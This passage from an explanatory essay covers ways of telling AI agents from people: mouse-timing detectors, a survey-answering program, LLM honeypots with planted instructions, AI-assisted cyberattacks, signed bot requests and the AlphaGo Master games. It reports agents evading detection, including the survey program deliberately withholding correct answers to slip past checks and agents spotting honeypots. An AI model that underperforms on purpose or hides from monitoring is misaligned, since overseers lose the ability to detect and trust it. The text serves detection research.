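Choudhary and colleagues attribute the misses to the lack of an "agent" category, and argue that their result doesn't depend on how they simulated the bots. The second claim is doubtful because the detectors learned to recognize bots from artificial examples, some of which the researchers had deliberately made humanlike. Different examples could have changed what the detectors classified as a bot. XGBoost's perfect score also shows that a detector with only two categories can catch a new kind of agent, at least by luck.

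When the researchers added agents to the training data, their detectors caught every agent session in the tests, including those where agents replayed recordings of real people's cursor movements. The agents controlled the browser through Playwright, a common automation tool that issues clicks as commands and doesn't reproduce everything a physical mouse does. An ordinary agent click lasted less than 2 milliseconds, compared with about 110 for a person.

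The researchers had detected the automation tool, and they expect that agents controlling a computer in other ways would probably escape detection. They had expected to recognize agents by a rhythm of pausing, thinking and acting, but the features they designed to measure this turned out to be unnecessary. They tested only one model with one tool. Their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, but removing the features most closely tied to the type of task didn't reduce the detection of agents.

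Other studies find differences among agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) could tell six agents apart by their mouse and keyboard activity when their network traits were similar. Agents that worked from screenshots moved the pointer farther than Skyvern, which also reads the page's underlying structure. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identified which of 14 language models was controlling an agent, with an $F_1$ score of up to 0.96. But a classifier trained on one harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, didn't work on another. The study included no human visitors because it assumed the site already knew that an agent was present.

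Agents are also hard to tell apart from older bots. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared people, scripted bots and agents doing the same shopping tasks. People's behavior varied most from one visit to the next, bots' varied least, and agents' was often in between. One of the study's classifiers mistook 46 bot visits for agent visits, and another mistook 47.

These studies mostly tested agents that weren't built to evade detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) tested one that was. It passed the study's connection and session checks, but the timing between its actions still differed from a person's. An operator can copy human timing without making the agent's decisions worse.

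### Survey answers from a program

Online surveys pay people small sums to answer questions, which gives people an incentive to automate their answers. Researchers have long included attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, to screen out people who click without reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys by itself and tested it on a range of these checks. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

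The program imitated human telemetry as well as human answers. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Bots Can Manipulate Online Polls, New Research Shows*, it adjusted its reading time to the education level of the person it was pretending to be, produced humanlike mouse movements, and made and corrected typing errors.

One group of checks worked somewhat like a chess test, in that answering too well was suspicious. Westwood calls them "reverse shibboleth" questions, which a language model can answer easily but most people can't. The program could get past them by withholding correct answers. Survey respondents get paid whether or not their answers are clever, whereas a chess cheat who plays badly on purpose loses games.

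Attention checks can make the problem slightly worse. Suppose people pass a check 95% of the time and 100 of 1,000 respondents are programs like Westwood's. Removing everyone who fails would remove about 45 people and probably no programs, raising the programs' share from 10% to about 10.5%. The check would still remove careless people, as it was designed to do.

A small number of false responses can change a result. If 1,000 people are evenly divided on a question, adding 64 programs that all give the same answer raises that answer's share to 53%.

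Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger and conflated distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026, and they posted the submitted version. One of the five authors works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

Westwood's experiment shows what a program can do, but not how many survey respondents are programs. That base rate is hard to measure because programs that pass attention checks go uncounted. The survey company Verasight notes in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people. This difference could expose them if researchers had a human baseline for comparison, but researchers usually run a survey because nobody knows how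 people will answer.

Verasight argues that solutions exist, although it has a commercial interest in saying so. The more promising countermeasures control who can enter a survey rather than evaluate the answers. A company can mail invitations to randomly chosen addresses or check people's identity documents. Both make it harder for one operator to pose as hundreds of respondents, but neither stops an invited person from having an agent fill out the questionnaire.

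### Intruders and honeypots

Detection matters most when an agent breaks into a computer network. Defenders sometimes set up a honeypot, a computer that looks like an easy target but has no real use. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so few visitors are honest users. The investigator then has to determine whether an intruder is a person, a script following fixed steps, or a language-model agent.

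*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot that combines two tests. The first is planted text that asks a language model to answer a question or do something unrelated to the attack. A simple script can't understand the request, but an agent may obey it. The second is response time. The researchers assumed that a person could understand the text but couldn't respond as quickly as a language model, so an intruder who responds both sensibly and very quickly is probably an agent.

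A response to planted text is good evidence because people and scripts would seldom produce one by accident. The absence of a response is much weaker evidence and is becoming more so. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly build models and harnesses to resist planted instructions. Some agents can also recognize honeypots. One attack program correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

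Neither test would catch a person who asks a chatbot for each command and then types it in, because that person reads the planted text with human judgment and responds at human speed.

### Speed as a sign of an agent

In November 2025 Anthropic described a real attack in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the attack with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organizations. According to SecureWorld's summary, *Anthropic* (2025), the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The attack ran faster than human operators could have managed.

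Anthropic could examine the attackers' requests directly because they were using its model, so it didn't need to infer from the attack that an AI was involved. The victims couldn't see those requests, and a model's developer can't see them either when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated attack tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none was novel. They used known weaknesses, most of which the victims could have fixed.

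Johnson describes a case in which an attacker chose a healthcare organization in Argentina and asked an agent to find a way in, without telling it how to search. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of database weakness.

Speed and persistence are more useful signs of attacks like these than superhuman skill. An experienced human could have used the same weaknesses, so an investigator who looked only for superhuman skill would miss the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tools search exhaustively and learn instantly from their failures. They also create a lot of activity, which makes them easy to detect.

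To identify an AI attacker, an investigator needs evidence of adaptation as well as speed, because simple scripts have long attacked computers faster than people can. Suppose a login attempt fails, and within a second the intruder tries something that makes sense only as a response to the error message. A person couldn't have responded that quickly, and a fixed script would probably have tried something else. One such step could be a coincidence, but an attack usually contains many.

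The NCSC warns that the tools may not stay easy to detect if future versions emphasize stealth more. An attacker who slows an agent to human speed loses some of its advantage but can partly compensate by running many slow agents at once against different targets.

Skill may also become a sign of AI. A week after its November report, the NCSC described new test results as "a significant step up in cyber capability". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which contained no planted flaws. The test results don't change what the NCSC had seen in actual attacks, but they make the lack of novelty in those attacks a poor guide to future ones.

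### Agents that identify themselves

Websites would need behavioral detectors less if agents identified themselves. Any program can send a false name, so Web Bot Auth, a system that several bot-detection companies have begun to use, relies on cryptographic signatures instead.

The agent's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request to a website, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature in practice, so the website can be nearly certain which operator's agent sent the request. The website doesn't need a model of human behavior, and it will almost never mistake a person browsing normally for the agent.

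Signing is voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is human. Wang and colleagues list four of their seven agents as examples that may not participate, and an agent that does participate can choose which requests to sign.

Operators may also have a reason not to let their agents sign. Wang and colleagues turned on the free controls that Cloudflare, a large internet-services company, offers for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare completely blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognized Manus because Manus had identified itself. If agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block, their operators have an incentive to stop identifying them. A website could reverse the incentive by giving signed agents access that it refuses to anonymous ones.

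As more agents sign their visits, a site has fewer undeclared agents to deal with, but it should also trust each flag from its behavioral detector for unsigned visits less. Suppose that 10 of every 100 visits come from agents, and that the detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will flag 9.5 agents and 0.9 people on average, so 91% of its flags will be correct. If eight of the ten agents start signing, it will flag 1.9 of the remaining two and the same 0.9 people, so only 68% of its flags will be correct.

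A valid signature on an agent's request doesn't show who made the decision, because a person may have dictated every step. People can also ask an agent what to do and then do it by hand, which leaves no automated request to sign.

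## When nothing stronger can judge the action

The tests for chess and Go rely on a program that plays better than the suspect. If the suspect's helper is a public engine, an investigator can run the same engine and count how many moves match, even if no stronger engine exists. Detection is difficult when the helper is private and stronger than any program the investigator has, as AlphaGo was in 2016.

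Even the strongest available judge can make mistakes that nobody notices. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) describes a case from Awari, a board game in which players sow seeds around rows of pits. Two researchers checked the top two programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect, against a database of perfect play and found that they chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. The first program would therefore have disagreed with a perfect player at least 18% of the time, and before the database existed nobody could have said which player was wrong.

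Suppose a suspect always plays the single best move, but the investigator's engine finds that move in only 70% of positions. The suspect then matches the engine 70% of the time. If an honest champion matches it 65% of the time, the earlier formula requires about 3,600 moves for a threshold of 5 and 90% power. The engine would also wrongly classify 30% of the suspect's moves as mistakes.

### Sixty wins in a row

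Judging a result doesn't require a stronger player, because the rules of the game decide who won. On December 29, 2016, an unknown account began beating professional Go players on Tygem, a Korean server. It soon took the name Master and later moved to FoxGo, a Chinese server. By January 4 it had won 60 games and lost none, including three wins against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. According to Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, some reports counted one game as a tie because the opponent's connection had failed.

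After the 59th win, Aja Huang of DeepMind revealed that he was operating the account. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, then confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. Most people weren't surprised. Bambusch (2017), in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, writes that suspicion had grown with each win.

The table shows why. It gives the chance of winning 60 games in a row for players with different chances of winning each game, assuming the games are independent.

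| Chance of winning each game | Rating lead over opponents | Chance of 60 straight wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 in 1.2 billion billion |
| 75% | 191 | 1 in 31 million |
| 90% | 382 | 1 in 560 |
| 99% | 798 | 55% |

Master's opponents included many of the best players in the world, so even a 75% chance of winning each game would have been extraordinary for a person. DeepMind rated this version of AlphaGo at 4,858. Against an opponent rated 3,900, higher than any human has reached, the Elo formula gives it a 99.6% chance of winning each game and a 79% chance of winning 60 in a row. AlphaGo was about 25 million times as likely to win all 60 games as a person with a 75% chance in each. This estimate is rough because the ratings of programs and people may not be exactly comparable.

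Nakamura's 46 games were much weaker evidence than Master's 60. His opponents were far below him, and Kramnik had picked those games out of thousands, while Master's 60 games were its whole record.

Still, the results showed only how strong the account was, not who had built the program or chosen each move. Many observers suspected that another team had built it, since Chinese and South Korean researchers had said they were working on a Go program. DeepMind staff later disclosed that Master's operator had twice accidentally entered a different move from the one AlphaGo chose.

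The games were also fast, most allowing 20 or 30 seconds per move. Rémi Coulom, who develops Go programs, told Scientific American that a fast pace favors the computer. A fair baseline for Master would therefore have been how well people do in fast games.

### Counting improbability in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a general way to score results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, starts with a ranking of all the possible outcomes from worst to best. He then asks what share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred:

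$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

Optimization can be measured in bits. An outcome in the top half of possible outcomes scores 1 bit, one in the top quarter scores 2, and one in the top 1,024th scores 10. If some outcomes are more likely than others, each is weighted by its probability without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) calls these probabilities the default distribution, and notes that they can describe what happens either if nobody acts or after some standard action.

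The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a chess player makes 40 moves with 30 legal options each, and every position has one best move. An ordinary player who finds 20 of the best moves scores 62 bits compared with someone who moves at random, but only 0.8 bits compared with honest players who find each best move half the time. A perfect player scores 196 bits on the random baseline and 40 on the human one. A high score therefore suggests a superhuman source only if the baseline is human.

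However, the number of human results limits how high a score measured against them can be. Suppose an investigator has 100,000 comparable results and the suspect's beats them all. Counting the suspect's own result, the share of results at least as good as the suspect's is one in 100,001, which gives 16.6 bits. That is the maximum for a list of this size, so someone who barely beat the best person gets the same score as someone who did ten times as well. The true share may be smaller, but 100,000 results can only establish, with 95% confidence, that it is below about three in 100,000, which corresponds to at least about 15 bits.

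The limit is much lower for rarer kinds of decisions. If only 50 companies have faced a similar choice, outperforming all of them gives less than 6 bits.

Seventeen bits isn't enough to accuse anyone, because an honest winner can score that too. If 100,001 honest people enter a contest, one of them has to finish first. The winner may have been lucky, since someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million scores nearly 24 bits without making a good decision. Repeating the contest helps to rule out luck, but a skilled, honest champion may win again.

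Several readers raised related problems in comments on *measuring optimization power*. One pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another imagined a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can suddenly accomplish more than Einstein. A third objected that the measure ignores the number of attempts. The best of 1,000 attempts typically scores about 10 bits by luck alone.

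Teamwork has a similar effect. A hundred specialists who spend a year on a problem may do better than any of 100,000 people who each work on it alone for a day. The investigator needs to compare the action with results from people who had similar resources, time and colleagues, and for the most ambitious projects few such results may exist.

Yudkowsky argues that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer, because it would be very surprising without one. A reader replied that this repeats the mistake behind p-values, and that the strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. If every optimizer scored at least 100 bits, an outcome that scored 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries.

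If an account had won 45 of 60 games against Master's opponents, and they were its equals on paper, it would have scored about 14 bits. But a program with a 99.6% chance of winning each game would almost never lose 15 of them, so the record would suggest a very strong human or a weaker program rather than AlphaGo.

### A move that looked like a mistake

Sometimes a decision attracts attention because experts can't understand it. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a familiar way of pressing on an opponent's stone from a diagonal, but unusually far from the edge of the board. According to a Go player in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37*, the commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he thought the position had to be a mistake. Lee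 took nearly 15 minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

Google, which owns DeepMind, said after the match that a human would have had a one in 10,000 chance of playing the move. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won, so such a low probability doesn't rule out that a human played a move.

Such moves may even be common, because the figure applies to one particular move and a Go position has hundreds of legal ones. If 100 of them each have a one in 10,000 chance of being played, a player will choose one of them on 1% of turns, or about once in a typical professional game. Anyone who searches a finished game for its strangest move should therefore expect to find one about this unlikely.

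A move points to a superhuman source only if people would rarely choose it and it is better than what they would have played instead. Rarity alone isn't enough because most rare moves are bad, such as a strong player's mouse slip. Even a move that meets both conditions could have come from a brilliant or lucky human.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly such a move points to a program. KataGo's main developer wrote in the discussion that a recent version of its network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search. If the same figure holds for AlphaGo, the move multiplies the odds that a program was playing by 0.25/0.0001, or 2,500. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds would still be 4 to 1 against a program. A fair calculation would also include every other move in the game, since the investigator chose this one because it was strange.

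The estimate that a human had a one in 10,000 chance of playing the move is also uncertain. It may have come from a network that DeepMind had trained to predict the moves of strong amateurs playing online. If so, the chance for a leading professional could have been higher.

The calculation gives a different answer for Lee's move 78, which AlphaGo had rated as unlikely and responded to badly. If a program, like a person, would play the move only once in 10,000 times, the ratio is 1 and the move provides no evidence of a program. An investigator therefore needs a model of the program as well as a model of people.

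Stronger engines have since changed how both moves are judged. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after move 78. Lee's move therefore worked because of a weakness in AlphaGo, though his win made it seem at the time that the move would have beaten anyone.

KataGo's developer says that modern engines' assessment of the game hardly changes around move 37, and that other moves were about equally good. The move was sound but strange, so it is better evidence of an unfamiliar style than of superhuman strength, which AlphaGo showed by winning the match.

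Investigators can judge old Go moves in hindsight because people kept the game records and later built stronger engines. They have to compare those moves with human play from the same period, because professionals have since learned from engines. The stronger engines may also have blind spots. The developer says Go programs are far better than people at weighing long-term advantages in quiet positions, but that professionals can still occasionally calculate sharp tactical fights more accurately. In such a fight, the program could mark a correct human move as an error.

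Waiting for a better judge helps little when someone has to act now, or when the decision leaves no complete record. For example, nobody can rerun a company's year with a different strategy, whereas an engine can recreate a Go position from 2016 exactly.

### Inferring a goal from behavior

If nobody can value the options, an investigator might try to work out what the suspect was aiming for. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behavior. An agent chooses actions to reach a goal, while a device follows fixed rules for responding to its surroundings. The method calculates how probable the observed actions are for agents, averaged over possible goals, and for devices, averaged over possible rules. Calling these probabilities $M_g$ and $M_d$, and starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

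$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons, though it could make errors. A device's next step depended only on its last step and what was directly in front of it.

| Path | More likely explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
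| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Indirect route, 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The indirect route gave stronger evidence of an agent than the straight one because it led to a balloon that was hard to reach. Simple reactions were unlikely to lead there, even by a poor route.

The answers depend on the investigator's assumptions. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The method favored an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 when agents could change goals, but favored a device by about a trillion to 1 when each agent had to keep one goal. The investigator also has to know the layout of the world, list the possible goals and decide which rules a device could follow, so Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability.

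MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It asks how much better an observer can predict behavior by assuming a goal than by assuming random choice. For a single choice among $k$ options, where option $d$ has value $U(d)$, it is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d) - \ln\frac{1}{k}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta U(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta U(d')}}$$

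Here $\pi_\beta(d)$ is the predicted chance of each option, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the chooser picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the chooser's actual choices, and the measure uses the $\beta$ that predicts them best. The prediction has the same softmax form that failed to fit chess players.

For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction an 80% chance, compared with 50% for a random guess, so

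$$\text{MEG} = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because consistent avoidance is equally unlikely to be an accident.

Easy goals provide less evidence. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal. The score for the stated goal fell even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because more kinds of behavior would now succeed.

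MEG requires the investigator to choose which outcomes to examine. If the mouse is after warmth and the investigator measures only cheese, the score may be misleadingly low. To calculate the score, the investigator must also be able to try other behavior in the same environment. A record of past actions isn't enough, so MEG can't be used for most real decisions that nobody can repeat.

Trying many possible goals creates another problem, because any behavior fits some goal perfectly. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking sequence. Someone might have wanted exactly that sequence, but describing that goal takes as much information as listing the flips. An inferred goal is useful only if it predicts more information about the behavior than it takes to describe. An investigator could therefore infer a goal from the first half of a record and test whether it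 predicts the second half.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that MacDermott and colleagues' definition has conceptual and technical problems, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But even an objective measure wouldn't distinguish people from programs, because both pursue goals. Lee and AlphaGo were both trying to win at Go, so either method should classify both as goal-directed.

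To tell a program from a person, an investigator has to compare its choices with a model of human limits instead of with random choice. Suppose people in the mouse's position would find the cheese 80% of the time and a program always would. Each success by the program provides $\ln(1/0.8)$, or 0.22 nats, of evidence against a human, compared with 0.69 against random choice. Multiplying the odds by 3.5 million would take 68 successes in a row.

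The 80% depends on how often people choose well, which is hard to measure when nobody knows which choice is best. Some human limits are easier to measure because they don't depend on the quality of the choices. For example, Master played about ten games a day with little or no rest, which made many players suspect it was a program even though they couldn't judge its moves.
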